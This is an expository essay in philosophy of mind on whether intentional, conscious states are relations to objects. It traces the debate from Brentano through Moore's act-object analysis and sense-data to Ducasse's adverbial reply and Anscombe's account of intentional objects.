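# Is Consciousness a Relation to an Object? Intentional Objects, Content and What Does Not Exist

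## What it is for a mental state to be about something

A mental state has intentionality when it is of, about or directed at something. A woman who sees a bottle on the table has an experience of a bottle. If she thinks of a singer, her thought is about that singer, and if she expects a letter, her expectation is directed at a letter. A man who hallucinates a bottle when the table is empty would also describe his experience as "of a bottle".

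Grammatically, "of" and "about" join two things, but philosophers disagree over whether a conscious state of something involves two things. Some hold that the state is a relation between a subject and something else, which might be the bottle itself, an inner stand-in for it or something more abstract. Others hold that the state is just a way the subject is, and that the words after "of" specify which way. G. E. Moore and C. J. Ducasse debated this about the sensation of blue in the first half of the twentieth century, and a similar dispute continues about perception and thought in general.

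A mental state is intentional if it is about something. Intending to post a letter is an intentional state, but so are believing that it has arrived and dreading what is in it. The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere* and has little to do with intending to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow with arrows for different targets.

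A more precise definition of "intentionality" can assume from the start that it is a relation. David Bourget, for instance, has in some of his work used the word for a certain relation to propositions (a proposition is what a "that"-clause expresses, such as that grass is green). To avoid this assumption, Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, define intentionality through examples. It is whatever we notice in our own thoughts and visual experiences when we feel inclined to call them "of" or "about" something. They leave out the beliefs that a person keeps while asleep, because nobody can notice those by introspection in the same direct way. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, a dialogue whose characters defend rival views, also define it through examples, using a beer bottle and a pop singer.

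They call what an intentional state represents its *content*, and they use that word neutrally too. The content of a thought about the singer might turn out to be the singer, an abstract entity, or a feature of the thinker's own mind. Everyone in the dispute can therefore agree that such thoughts have content while disagreeing about what content is.

Many intentional states, such as seeing a rose, are also conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them. Some philosophers think that consciousness alone is enough to make certain states about something, and they call this kind of aboutness *phenomenal intentionality*. For them, whether the intentionality of an experience is a relation is a question about the structure of consciousness.

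### Objects of thought

The modern discussion starts from Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wanted a mark that would separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, and he proposed that "every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". When we judge, he said, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, hate or desire, there is something we love, hate or desire. He called this feature the "intentional inexistence" of an object and held that no physical phenomenon has it.

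Many later readers have taken Brentano's word "inexistence" to mean non-existence. Crane argues in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence* that this is a misreading. The prefix means "in", so the word says that the object exists in the mental act. In 1874 Brentano thought that the colours we see and the sounds we hear are all appearances, signs of a reality that science cannot reach, and that each is present in the act of seeing or hearing it. The passage thus claims that every mental state has an object. Brentano was not contrasting objects that exist with objects that do not, or trying to explain how anyone can think of something that does not exist, such as a dragon.

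In present usage, an *intentional object* is what a state is of or about, whether or not it exists. Crane (2001), in *Intentional objects*, thinks we should not ask what kind of thing these objects are. Replacing "object" with "thing" preserves the sense of "physical object" but turns "object of attention" into nonsense. The word "object" in "intentional object" works as it does in "object of attention". To call London the object of someone's thought is only to say that they are thinking of London, not to describe its nature. Events, numbers, gods and ghosts can all be objects in this sense, as McGinn observes in *The Objects of Intentionality*, and some of them exist while others do not.

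Crane argues against John Searle's remark that an intentional object is an object like any other. If intentional objects are ordinary existing things, if they are what our mental states are about, and if those states can be about what does not exist, then some existing things do not exist. Crane regards the second claim as a definition and the third as very hard to deny, so he rejects the first. If he is right, we can say that the intentional object of a child's thought is a dragon without supposing that the thought relates the child to an entity of any kind.

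Someone who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. The thought that Hesperus is shining and the thought that Phosphorus is shining are usually said to have the same intentional object but different contents. Bourget and Mendelovici do not assume this distinction at the outset, because they think it is not obvious before any theorising that an intentional state has two components of different natures. Their caution seems right, and this report distinguishes content from object only to keep the question of what someone represents separate from the question of whether it exists.

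Printed words and paintings are also about things, but ink in the shape of "dragon" is about dragons only because people use it that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* makes the same point about sounds, which become words when a speaker or a community gives them meaning. Intentionality is *derived* if it depends in this way on other intentionality, and *original* if it does not. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two because he thinks the supposedly original kind is itself a product of natural selection. For those who do draw the line, the argument about relations concerns original intentionality, since both sides agree that a word depends on something outside itself for its meaning.

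### Relations and what they require

Roundness, as in "A is round", is a *monadic* property, which a thing has without standing in a relation to anything. Being taller than, as in "A is taller than B", is a *relation*, and the things that stand in it, A and B, are its *relata* (singular *relatum*).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016), a relation differs from a property in running from a subject to a terminus, even when these are the same thing. Counting the things involved is not quite enough to tell relations from properties, because if identity is a relation, everything bears it to itself, and so a relation can involve just one thing. The fact that a mental state belongs to a single person does not settle whether it involves a relation either. Being married to Cleopatra belonged to Antony alone, yet he had that property only by standing in a relation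 to her.

Bourget's *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality* offers a more useful indicator. If A's being a certain way implies that some distinct thing B exists, but A's merely existing does not, then being that way probably involves a relation to B. Ann's being taller than Ben meets this condition, since it implies that Ben exists, but her being round-faced does not meet it. We can also ask whether Ann's sensing blue or thinking of a dragon implies that anything exists besides Ann and her state.

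The indicator works because philosophers usually take a relation to require that the things it relates exist. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, then Caesar existed. Bourget treats this requirement as part of what "relation" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) presents Uriah Kriegel's argument for it, which is an analogy. Just as there cannot be an instance of roundness without something round, there cannot be an instance of a relation if one of the things it relates is missing.

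In an appendix of 1911, Brentano noted that if one thing is larger than another, both must exist, and that the same is true of cause and effect, whereas thinking requires only that the thinker exist. Someone who denies that there are dragons is right precisely because dragons do not exist. He concluded that thinking might not be a relation but only something like one, and suggested the word "quasi-relational". As Crane remarks, the principle that only what exists can stand in relations belongs to the realism that most analytic philosophers now share, and was not part of Brentano's outlook in 1874. Crane accepts the principle himself. The philosophers who resist it are mostly those who think that there are objects that do not exist and that a mind can be related to them.

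### Two questions and four kinds of answer

Blue and dragons raise different difficulties, which are easy to confuse because both come up as questions about "the object" of a state.

Philosophers can agree that there is blue in the world and still disagree about whether the blue in a sensation is distinct from the sensing of it. Moore holds that it is, since he divides a sensation into awareness and object. A thought of a dragon raises a different problem, because there are no dragons. A dragon would plainly be distinct from a thought, so the question is whether the thought needs a dragon, or anything else, to be its object.

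Whether sensing blue is a relation to an object does not settle whether thinking of a dragon is one. A philosopher may hold that blue is distinct from the sensing of it and still deny that a person thinking of a dragon is related to anything. Another may deny that sensing blue has an object and yet treat the thought as a relation to a proposition about dragons. Blue could also be distinct from the sensing of it without being independent of it. On Barry Smith's reading, which Crane follows, the Brentano of 1874 took perceiving a colour to be a relation between two mental items, the act of sensing and the quality sensed, with the quality existing only in the mind. So even a sound proof that blue is distinct from the sensing of it would not show that blue exists when nobody senses it.

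The main accounts of content fall into four families.

| What the state involves | Seeing a bottle | Thinking of a dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary things (the *naive view*) | A relation to the bottle, or to the fact that it is there | No dragon to serve as relatum, so no content, or content of another sort |
| Special objects | A relation to a *sense-datum*, an item that really has the qualities that appear | A relation to an object that does not exist |
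| Abstract entities (the *abstract contents view*) | A relation to a property or proposition, such as the property of being a bottle | A relation to a property or proposition, such as the property of being a dragon |
| Features of the state (the *aspect view*) | Experiencing in a certain way, with no relatum | Thinking in a certain way, with no relatum |

The second row contains two theories, introduced for different reasons. Philosophers brought in sense-data largely to explain how an oasis and a mirage can look the same. Non-existent objects are supposed to give thoughts of Zeus and Pegasus something to be about. A person could accept either theory without the other, and could also combine rows, holding that accurate perception relates us to ordinary things and hallucination relates us to something else.

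The current debate among those who believe in phenomenal intentionality is between the positions in the last two rows. Adam Pautz and Bourget defend relational accounts, while Kriegel, Angela Mendelovici, Katalin Farkas and David Pitt deny that the structure is relational. Bourget and Mendelovici disagree despite having written together for years, which is some evidence that the dispute isn't due to an oversight that one side could easily correct.

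Naive realism is the naive view applied to perception. On this view, accurate experiences relate us to ordinary things, such as a bottle. A relational view of experience does not require this. Bourget holds a relational view but finds naive realism implausible, because he thinks experiences most likely relate us to abstract entities such as properties.

A relational view differs from externalism, the view that the content of a person's mental state depends partly on the environment. Bourget compares experience to mass. An object of two kilograms stands in a relation to the number 2 simply because of how the object is in itself. In the same way, the state of a person's brain might determine which abstract entity that person's experience is a relation to.

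### Intentionality and intensionality

Intensionality, with an "s", is a feature of sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can change whether it is true, or if it mentions something whose existence we can't infer from it. Reports of belief can have both features. Lois Lane believes that she loves Superman, and Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes that she loves Clark Kent" seems false. We can infer from "the sun is bright" that the sun exists, but we can't infer from "Kant believed that phlogiston causes combustion" that phlogiston exists.

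In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm proposed identifying intentional phenomena by such features of the sentences that report them. The third part of his test required that neither the report nor its denial imply that the reported belief is true. The test excludes some intentional phenomena and admits some things that are not mental. If Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan, then he saw Robert Zimmerman, whatever he knew about Dylan's name, and there had to be a Dylan for him to see. Seeing is about as clear a case of intentionality as there is, yet this report of it is not intensional. Knowledge is also a counterexample, because nobody can know what is false. Conversely, "it is a law of nature that all Ps are Q" is intensional, because even if everything that is Q is also R, it need not be a law that all Ps are R. Yet a law of nature is not a state of anyone's mind.

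In a 1965 paper, Elizabeth Anscombe treated an intentional object as a kind of grammatical object, the direct object of certain verbs. Crane objects that her criterion for those verbs is really a criterion of intensionality, and that it leaves out belief, as she admitted. We talk of objects of thought and experience when we try to describe what thinking and experiencing are like, and he also sees no reason to expect the grammar of these reports to explain the nature of the states.

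## Moore's division of a sensation into awareness and object

According to the *act-object analysis*, a conscious state consists of an awareness and a distinct object of that awareness. G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument for this view in 1903, using the sensation of blue as his example. Moore, a former idealist, wanted to undermine one of the claims used to support idealism.

### To be is to be perceived

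Idealists held that reality is spiritual. In *The Refutation of Idealism*, Moore attacked a premise that he thought all their arguments needed, that *esse* is *percipi*, meaning that to be is to be perceived, or more broadly to be experienced. Without this premise, their conclusion might still be true, but they would have given no reason to believe it. Moore did not try to disprove the conclusion itself, and even wrote that he devoutly hoped it was true.

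Moore found three things that the premise could mean. It could be a definition of the word "real", but it would be a bad one, and nobody intends it that way. It could mean that being experienced is one part of what we call being real, which raises the question of whether anything that has the other part must be experienced too. This question leads to the third reading, that existing and being experienced are different things but necessarily connected. Moore thought only this reading was important.

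Moore admitted that he could not refute the premise on this reading. If an idealist called it self-evident, he could reply only that he did not find it so. But he suspected that anyone who saw that existing and being experienced are as different as green and sweet would not find it self-evident either. He thought idealists accepted it because they confused blue with the sensation of blue. If these were the same thing, blue obviously could not exist without the sensation of it. Some idealists insisted that the two are distinct but inseparable, because they form an "organic unity". Moore thought these idealists admitted the difference in words and then reasoned as though there were none.

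### Blue and green

His argument that blue is not the sensation of blue has five steps.

1. The sensation of blue differs from the sensation of green.
2. Both are sensations, so they have something in common, which Moore calls "consciousness".
3. Every sensation therefore contains two elements: consciousness, and whatever makes it differ from other sensations. Moore calls the second element the "object". In these two sensations the objects are blue and green.
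4. Blue is therefore neither the whole sensation of blue nor the consciousness in it. To identify it with either would be to confuse a part with the whole, or one part with another.
5. "Blue exists" and "the sensation of blue exists" therefore make different claims, and blue could exist when nobody senses it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third does not follow from them, because things can be alike in one respect and different in another without having two elements. Moore treats sensations like letters in matching envelopes, where the envelopes are alike, the letters differ, and we can take the letters out. But blue and green are alike in being colours, and they also differ. By Moore's reasoning, blue should consist of colour plus a second element that makes it blue instead of green. Yet if we try to subtract colour from blue, no element remains that we could add to colour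 to get blue back.

The third step also assumes that the differing element is the colour blue. Strictly, the one sensation differs from the other in being a sensation *of blue*. Being a sensation of blue might consist in a relation to a colour, or it might be a manner of sensing, and we cannot tell which by comparing the two sensations.

Even if a sensation has the two elements Moore distinguishes, it does not follow that either can exist without the other, because some distinct things cannot exist apart. A note's pitch and loudness are distinct, since two notes can share a pitch and differ in loudness, yet no note can have a pitch without some loudness. Ducasse made this objection in an essay for Schilpp's collection *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942). He observed that cat and dog, or green and sweet, are distinct in a way that implies each can exist without the other. A cat and its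 spinal cord, or blue and colour, are also distinct, but not in that way. Moore needs blue and the sensing of it to be distinct in the way that green and sweet are.

Moore says that we "can and must" conceive of blue existing while the sensation of it does not. If blue is not the sensation, then "blue exists and nobody senses it" is not a contradiction. But he had already granted that a necessary connection can hold between distinct things, and that he could not refute someone who asserted one. So he is entitled only to a narrower conclusion than the fifth step, namely that nobody can argue that blue exists only when sensed on the ground that blue is the sensation of it. This damages any idealist who reasons in this way, though Moore said that he must leave it unproved that they all do.

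### The blue bead

Philosophers of the time usually called blue the "content" of the sensation of blue. Moore took this to mean that blue is a quality of the sensation, which is a much narrower sense of "content" than the neutral one introduced earlier. In his sense, blue is also part of the content of a blue flower. On the content theory, the sensation of blue contains consciousness just as a blue bead contains glass or a blue beard contains hair, so the blue would be related to the consciousness in the same way as it is related to the glass.

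A blue bead is not aware of its colour. If consciousness were blue in the same way, it would be a "blue awareness", in Moore's phrase, but that would not explain how there is an awareness *of* blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* presents him as finding it absurd that an experience should be blue as a bead is blue, but his own wording is more cautious. He wrote that introspection did not tell him for certain whether his awareness was blue, and that he saw no reason to think it was, though it was possible. He was sure only that, whether or not it was blue, his awareness had another relation to blue.

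Moore called the relation between awareness and its object unique, and said it is what we always mean by "knowing". It holds between a person and a colour, a person and a table, and a person and their own awareness. His case against the idealists depends on the relation being the same in every case. Idealists believe that they are sometimes aware of other minds, and that those minds go on existing when they are not aware of them. Moore argued that if awareness of blue is the same relation, then blue is no more an inseparable aspect of the experience than another mind is, and merely having a sensation already puts a person outside the circle of their own ideas. He added that an idealist who treats every object of awareness as a mere content of it must treat himself the same way, and so can never be aware that he exists or that reality is spiritual.

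The bead is a good example against the content theory because it separates having a colour from being aware of one, but it does not show that being aware of a colour is a relation. One can agree that awareness of blue is more than a conscious thing's being blue and still think, as Ducasse later did, that "of blue" tells us what kind of awareness it is. Even if awareness is always the same relation, that does not help Moore much. A woman out walking may be aware of a hill and of a headache. The hill was there before she noticed it, but there are no headaches that nobody feels. Even if she is aware of both in the same sense, only the headache depends on her awareness. So Moore cannot infer that blue is independent of us from the fact that other minds are independent of us.

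### Looking for the awareness

Moore held that every sensation contains an awareness, but he conceded that this awareness is difficult to find by introspection. When he tried to introspect the sensation of blue, he could easily pick out the blue, but the awareness seemed to vanish, as if it were transparent, so that "we look through it and see nothing but the blue". He thought this explained why so many philosophers had taken the sensation and the colour for a single thing.

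Moore's explanation lets his opponents give an equally good one. They look and find only blue, and they conclude that there is nothing else to find. Nor can anyone observe a relation between the awareness and the blue when only the blue is visible. Moore answered that we can make out the awareness "if we look attentively enough" and know that there is something to look for. But finding it gives little independent evidence to someone who had to know beforehand that it was there. Bertrand Russell at first accepted the distinction on introspective grounds, but he gave it up in 1919 because he no longer thought that anyone could discover it empirically.

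Martinis (2025), in *Moore on awareness, transparency, and Erlebnis*, argues that this difficulty changed Moore's view of how we are aware of our own mental acts. In 1905 Moore held that we observe them much as we observe coloured things. He could see a red book beside a blue one, and could also observe himself observing them. In a paper he presented in December 1909, he proposed, in effect, that we compare experiences over time. He sees one colour now and another later, and is conscious of both in exactly the same sense. Since the colours differ and the consciousness does not, the consciousness must be distinct from both colours.

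This improves on the 1903 argument because it does not assume that a sensation has parts. But seeing blue at noon and seeing green at one o'clock are two events, and the consciousness in them is the same only in that both are of one general kind, being conscious of a colour. Moore can therefore conclude that this kind is not the colour blue, but not that the event at noon involved two things.

Two of Moore's contemporaries, G. F. Stout and George Dawes Hicks, objected to the idea that we observe our own acts. A colour and the seeing of it may be two things, but a sensation and our awareness of having it do not seem to be two in the same way. Stout compared the difference to that between jumping a ditch and jumping a jump, an example Ducasse later used. Hicks read his criticism aloud in March 1910 with Moore present. In a book review published that year, Moore adopted a different view, derived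 from Edmund Husserl, that we *live through* our acts (in German, *erleben*) rather than observe them. Martinis infers from these dates that the criticism influenced Moore, though she does not know in which month the review appeared.

By 1916 Moore held that an act I live through, such as judging, exists only as long as I live through it. He thought the existence of the things we sense is not limited in this way. When a spark from a firework burns out, I observe that it has ceased to exist, but when I turn my head away from it, I observe only that it is no longer presented to me. This gave him a way to distinguish acts from objects without observing the awareness itself.

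Martinis doubts that we can observe an act going out of existence when we stop living through it. Someone who abandons a problem and finds the solution in their head an hour later may have gone on thinking about it unconsciously. It is also doubtful that we can observe the object continuing to exist. A man who turns away from a firework has good reason to believe that the spark is still burning, but he can no longer observe whether the patch of light he directly sensed is still there too.

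McGinn thinks more careful looking would not help, because the structure Moore was looking for isn't there. In *Act and Object Dismantled*, he suggests that philosophers took the act-object model from the physical world, where bodies act on each other, and projected it onto the mind, much as physicists once pictured the atom as a small solar system. He denies that seeing has any object. The cup on the table causes the experience but is not a constituent of it, and an inner sense-datum cannot be what we see, because nothing in the mind is visible. Similarly, we do not feel heat as the motion of molecules. He proposes that experience is more like a wave passing through water. When someone sees a red cup, their consciousness is "red-cupping". McGinn admits that this "Ripple Theory" is almost impossible to state.

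His point about heat does not establish his conclusion. We do not feel heat *as* molecular motion, but we may still be feeling molecular motion, just as a person can see Venus without seeing it as Venus. A model can also fit the mind even if we borrowed it from elsewhere. But McGinn's suggestion about the model's origin makes it harder to rely on how natural the model seems, and Moore had little other evidence from introspection. The better case for objects of sensation comes from experiences in which things are not as they appear.

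### From blue things to sense-data

Moore's 1903 paper does not discuss such experiences. If the blue we sense is always real and independent of us, he needed to say what is blue when a white wall looks blue. In lectures of 1910–11 he asked his audience to consider what happened when each of them saw an envelope. He said he had seen a patch of whitish colour with a certain size and shape, and he called such things *sense-data*. He distinguished the sense-datum from the envelope, so the two could have different properties.

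The reasoning depends on what Howard Robinson later named the *phenomenal principle*: if something appears blue to someone, then there is something blue of which that person is aware. The principle applies even when the senses mislead us. If a white wall looks bluish in the evening light, the person looking at it must, by the principle, be aware of something bluish, and since the wall is not bluish, this must be something other than the wall. Someone who closes their eyes after staring at a lamp may see a blue after-image. No blue surface is visible to them, but the principle still requires a blue thing. Likewise, it requires that a man who hallucinates a green bottle be aware of something green and bottle-shaped.

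It does not show that people who see a real green bottle are aware of a sense-datum too. To show that, philosophers added that an accurate experience and a deceptive one can be indistinguishable to the person having them, so the two must have objects of the same sort. Naive realists reject that addition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), most early defenders of sense-data agreed that only one person can apprehend a given sense-datum, and that it is distinct from the act of sensing it. Most also thought that it exists apart from the mind, but later in the twentieth century philosophers more often took sense-data to be mental. The theory has since lost most of its supporters, though *A Theory of Sense-Data* (2024) defends a version on which having a perceptual experience just is being acquainted with sense-data.

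The phenomenal principle is open to doubt, though it can sound like a truism. A road on a hot day can look wet, and nobody concludes that the driver is aware of something wet. Defenders will say that the driver only judges the road to be wet because of a shimmer, whereas the blue of an after-image is directly present to the mind. That may be right, but describing the after-image this way already assumes that it is a blue thing someone is aware of, and the principle was supposed to give us a reason to think so.

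A round coin seen at an angle looks elliptical. Moore had taken this to show that the sense-datum is elliptical and so is not the surface of the coin. In a paper of 1918–19, he considered whether the sense-datum might only *seem* elliptical, in which case it could be the coin's surface after all. Snowdon (2007), in *G. E. Moore on Sense-data and Perception*, distinguishes the claim that an experience relates a person to an object from the claim that the object's actual features explain what the experience is like. Moore always held the first claim, but on Snowdon's reading he held the second only early and late in his life. In between, he was prepared to accept that a person can be aware of an object that is not as it appears.

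Moore returned to the second claim in 1958, in his last article. It now seemed "quite plain" to him that if a wall looks bluish-white to him, he is directly seeing something bluish-white. He recalled that Russell had once called it nonsense to suppose that an after-image might look one colour and be another, and he now agreed. Snowdon agrees about after-images. A tree can look the wrong colour because the light is poor or the eyes are defective, but nothing like that can make an after-image look the wrong colour. It does not follow that the same is true of whatever a person directly sees when they look at a wall. That might be the wall's surface, which can look the wrong colour just as a tree can.

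Snowdon also questions the first claim. Moore thought he could speak of sense-data without taking sides, because he meant by the word only whatever an experience lets us pick out as "that". But he applied it to perception and also to dreams, hallucinations and after-images, where there may seem to be an object when there is none.

### The concession of 1942

When Moore reprinted his 1903 paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 1922, he wrote in the preface that it now seemed to him "very confused" and to contain a good many "down-right mistakes", but he did not say what they were. Twenty years later, in his reply to Ducasse in Schilpp's volume, he returned to the paper's conclusion that nothing exists only in being perceived. He agreed that his argument "did not even render this conclusion more probable than not", though he would not say that Ducasse had shown this. He also thought that the conclusion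 itself was wrong, because although the moon can exist when nobody perceives it, a toothache certainly cannot exist unless someone feels it.

Moore distinguished two uses of the word "blue". A blue tie stays blue in a dark wardrobe, where it does not look blue to anyone. When we call an after-image blue, we attribute a different quality to it, one that belongs to things we directly apprehend. His 1903 paper had claimed that this second quality could exist unperceived. He was now "very much inclined" to think that it could not, any more than a headache could exist unfelt. The comparison with headaches moved him towards this view, rather than Ducasse's theory of sensing, which he thought could not account for the coloured patches we see.

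Moore was also strongly inclined to believe that we directly see the surfaces of physical objects. He recognised that this conflicts with the view that nothing we directly see can exist unseen, because the surface of a table exists when nobody is looking. He described himself as completely puzzled. He could not even find a contradiction in the idea of an after-image that nobody sees, although he believed that there must be some good reason why no such after-images exist. By 1958 he had given up the belief that we directly see the surfaces of physical objects.

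Moore never gave up the act-object analysis. He still held that a blue after-image was an object he saw, but he now thought it existed only while he saw it. Awareness of such an object is not awareness of anything beyond one's own sensations, so he could no longer use the analysis against idealism, the purpose for which he had introduced it. He also needed a new reason to count the blue patch and the seeing of it as two things, since he no longer believed that either could occur without the other.

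## The word "of" in "a sensation of blue"

Moore took the "of" in "a sensation of blue" to stand for the same relation as in every other case of awareness. "The tasting of a lemon" seems to name two things, the tasting and the lemon. But "the dancing of a waltz" has the same form, and we don't think of a waltz as something apart from the dancing. So this grammar might show that experiences have objects, or only that English has a convenient way of describing experiences.

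### Two kinds of accusative

In Latin grammar, the accusative is the case of the direct object. In *Moore's "The Refutation of Idealism"*, Ducasse uses "accusative" to mean the thing that the direct object stands for. If Jack strikes Tom, the accusative of the striking is Tom himself, not the word "Tom".

Ducasse took the distinction he needed from the philosopher Samuel Alexander. We can strike a man or strike a stroke, and we can wave a flag or wave a farewell. A stroke is a case of striking, whereas a man is something else that the striking affects. Ducasse calls the stroke a *connate* accusative of striking and the man an *alien* accusative. The usual terms were "cognate" and "objective", but he avoided "objective" because he did not want to prejudge whether blue is an object of awareness.

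An accusative of either kind can be as general as the verb or more specific. Whatever a person jumps over is an obstacle, so "obstacle" is as general as "jumping", while a fence is only one sort of obstacle. Similarly, anyone who jumps makes a jump, but not every jump is a leap. Ducasse thinks the same four cases apply to tasting.

| Kind of accusative | Jumping | Tasting | Can it exist without the activity? |
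|---|---|---|---|
| Alien, as general as the verb | An obstacle | A physical substance | Yes |
| Alien, more specific | A fence or a ditch | Quinine | Yes |
| Connate, as general as the verb | A jump | A taste | No |
| Connate, more specific | A leap | Bitter | No |

A ditch can exist without anyone jumping it, but there cannot be a waltz unless someone dances it. Ducasse explains why by comparing nouns with verbs. "Waltz" names a kind of event. "Danced a waltz" names the same kind and adds that a case of it occurred, with the tense placing it in the past. For there to be a case of a kind of event is for such an event to happen, and here the event is someone's dancing. So a waltz that nobody danced would be an event that never happened. When people say that the waltz exists even when nobody is dancing, they mean that there is such a kind of dance. Ducasse can agree, since his claim is about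 cases of the kind.

Dancing does not depend on waltzes in return, because people can dance polkas instead. Sensing is similar, since people can sense without sensing blue.

This reasoning does not require the activity to be voluntary or to involve movement, so Ducasse applies it to tasting and seeing too. If bitter is a connate accusative of tasting, there is no bitter taste when nobody is tasting. But the distinction does not establish that bitter is connate. Moore would have classed it with quinine, as something alien to the tasting.

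### Tasting bitter and tasting quinine

Quinine is the substance that makes tonic water bitter. Someone drinking tonic water might say "I taste quinine" or "I taste bitter". Ducasse argues that the tasting is related differently to quinine than to bitter.

Part of his evidence is that we can be wrong in different ways. A woman who says "I see red" may have chosen the wrong word, but Ducasse thinks the belief she means to express cannot be false, because it concerns only what she sees at that moment. If she says "I see a rose", her belief also concerns how the thing would smell and feel, so it can be false even if her words are well chosen. This difference does not show that there are two relations of seeing. A man with something small in his closed hand may be certain that it is round and mistaken in thinking it a pearl, but he is holding it in only one sense of "hold".

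His other evidence is better. When someone hears a bell, Ducasse says, they hear a tone and take it as a sign that a bell is causing them to hear it. When someone tastes quinine, they taste something bitter and take quinine to be the cause. A baby can taste quinine without any opinion about causes, but we can drop the opinion from the account and keep the cause. "I taste bitter" does not fit this pattern, because there is no substance called bitter that gets onto the tongue and causes the taste. We explain tasting quinine partly in terms of tasting bitter, and if we had to explain tasting bitter in terms of yet another taste, the explanation would never end. So Moore was wrong to say that awareness is related to its object in the same way in every case. Ducasse points out that Moore himself had written elsewhere that we see a brown colour and see a coin in different senses of "see".

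Ducasse blames the mistake on *linguistic inertia*, the tendency to assume that the same word always means the same thing and that different words mean different things. We assume that "of" means the same in "the tasting of bitter" as in "the tasting of quinine". He thinks the temptation disappears when we notice that we also speak of "the striking of a jab" and "the striking of a man". Linguistic inertia also leads us to think that tasting and bitter must be separate things because the words are so different. But the words "dancing" and "waltz" are just as different, even though a waltz is a way of dancing.

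Ducasse prefers examples from taste because he thinks examples from sight add a further confusion. A man looking at a green apple also sees the pink of his own nose, though he pays no attention to it. The green and the pink appear in different places, so each is literally outside the other. This tempts philosophers to conclude that both colours are outside the mind, which does not follow.

Linguistic inertia would explain how someone could wrongly come to believe that bitter is an object of tasting, but it does not show that the belief is wrong. Such inertia may even have misled Ducasse. He asks what the connate accusative of tasting could be if it is not taste, and says he can no more think of an answer than he could say what the connate accusative of striking is if it is not a stroke. But "taste" can mean either an act of tasting, as in "have a taste of this", or a flavour, as in "a bitter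 taste". An act of tasting is certainly connate with tasting, but bitter is a kind of flavour, not a kind of act like a sip or a nibble. The difference is easier to notice with sight. A glimpse is connate with glimpsing, but we ordinarily call blue a colour, not a kind of glimpse. Ducasse's theory that to sense blue is to sense in a specific way may still be true, but he is wrong to think that common sense already agrees with it.

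### "Directly present to the mind"

Moore could grant that bitter is not an object of tasting in the way quinine is, but say it is an object in another way, because it is directly present to the mind. Ducasse asks what "directly present" means.

Quinine is directly present to the tongue when nothing is between them. A piece of lapis lazuli, a blue stone, is directly present to the eyes when nothing visible is in the way. But Ducasse holds that a mind, unlike a tongue, has no place in space. If so, "nothing between" cannot have its spatial meaning when we apply it to a mind and a bitter taste, and he complains that philosophers have not given it another. They may say that direct presence is whatever relation a mind has to blue when it is aware of blue. But this only picks out the relation without explaining what it is, so it could still be the relation that dancing has to a waltz.

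Ducasse also tries taking the phrase literally. Bitter tastes, nauseas and fears would then have to move about and come to rest beside minds, and being beside a mind would not be enough to make the mind aware of them. Suppose, then, that the bitter taste causes a change in the mind, and that this change is the tasting. The taste would then act on us just as quinine does, although everyone has agreed that we do not taste bitter the way we taste quinine. We would also still have to explain how the mind is aware of the change in itself, and Ducasse thinks only the connate relation could explain this.

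Moore would not have taken the phrase literally. He called the relation unique, and his defenders could say that it is too basic to define. Ducasse expected this answer and replied with Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of thing than we need. He thought that the connate relation and the relation to things like quinine account for every case, and that we therefore have no reason to add an indefinable one.

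The fact that nobody can define a relation is not a serious objection to it, because definitions have to stop somewhere. Ducasse's appeal to Ockham's razor is more persuasive, but only if his connate relation can do what Moore wanted the indefinable one to do. A dancer's waltzing is a waltz, but it is not an awareness of a waltz, so Ducasse still has to explain why sensing involves awareness when dancing does not. Still, he has shown that we cannot support the act-object analysis by saying that blue is directly present to us, because both sides can accept that statement while disagreeing about what makes it true.

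### Anscombe on direct objects

Ducasse treats "bitter" as the name of a kind of tasting. Anscombe argued in "The Intentionality of Sensation" (1965) that the words we use to say what a state is of need not name anything. She reprinted the paper in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981).

Anscombe imagines a grammar lesson about the sentence "John sent Mary a book". The teacher asks what John sent Mary, according to the sentence. The pupil answers "a book", and the teacher says that this is the direct object. It would be silly to ask which book, because the sentence is only an example and there is no such book. So the direct object is not a thing that the words "a book" stand for. It is not the words either, since John is not supposed to have sent Mary two words. She concludes that it is a mistake to ask what kind of thing a direct object is. A pupil understands what a direct object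 is if they can answer the teacher's question about any such sentence.

She thinks it is also a mistake to ask what kind of thing an intentional object is. "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true although there was no Zeus, whereas "The dog bit Zeus" cannot be true unless "Zeus" names something real. The Greeks did not worship an idea, though some philosophers would say that the object of their worship was their idea of Zeus. If thoughts of Zeus had ideas as their objects, thoughts of Winston Churchill should too, but someone who thinks of Churchill is thinking of the man.

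Anscombe also recognises *material objects*, in a special sense of the phrase. A hunter aims at what he thinks is a stag and shoots his father. The stag is the intentional object of his aim, because "a stag" describes what he took himself to be aiming at. He would also have agreed that he was aiming at a dark patch against the leaves, and there really was such a patch, which was his father's hat with his father's head in it. His father is therefore the material object of his aim. If the hunter had hallucinated the whole scene and hit his father by chance, his aim would have had no material object.

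Anscombe thinks that seeing, too, always has an intentional object and only sometimes a material one. In a test for squints, a patient turns handles until they see a bird in a nest, although the bird and the nest are on separate cards. The optician does not first have to teach the patient a new meaning of "see". So Anscombe rejects the view, common among philosophers of ordinary language at the time, that nobody can really see what is not there. She also rejects sense-data. She accepts that we can say a visual impression is what a person sees, just as we can say a direct object is what John sent. But she thinks defenders of sense-data are wrong to infer that people see impressions, just as it would be wrong to infer that John sent Mary a direct object.

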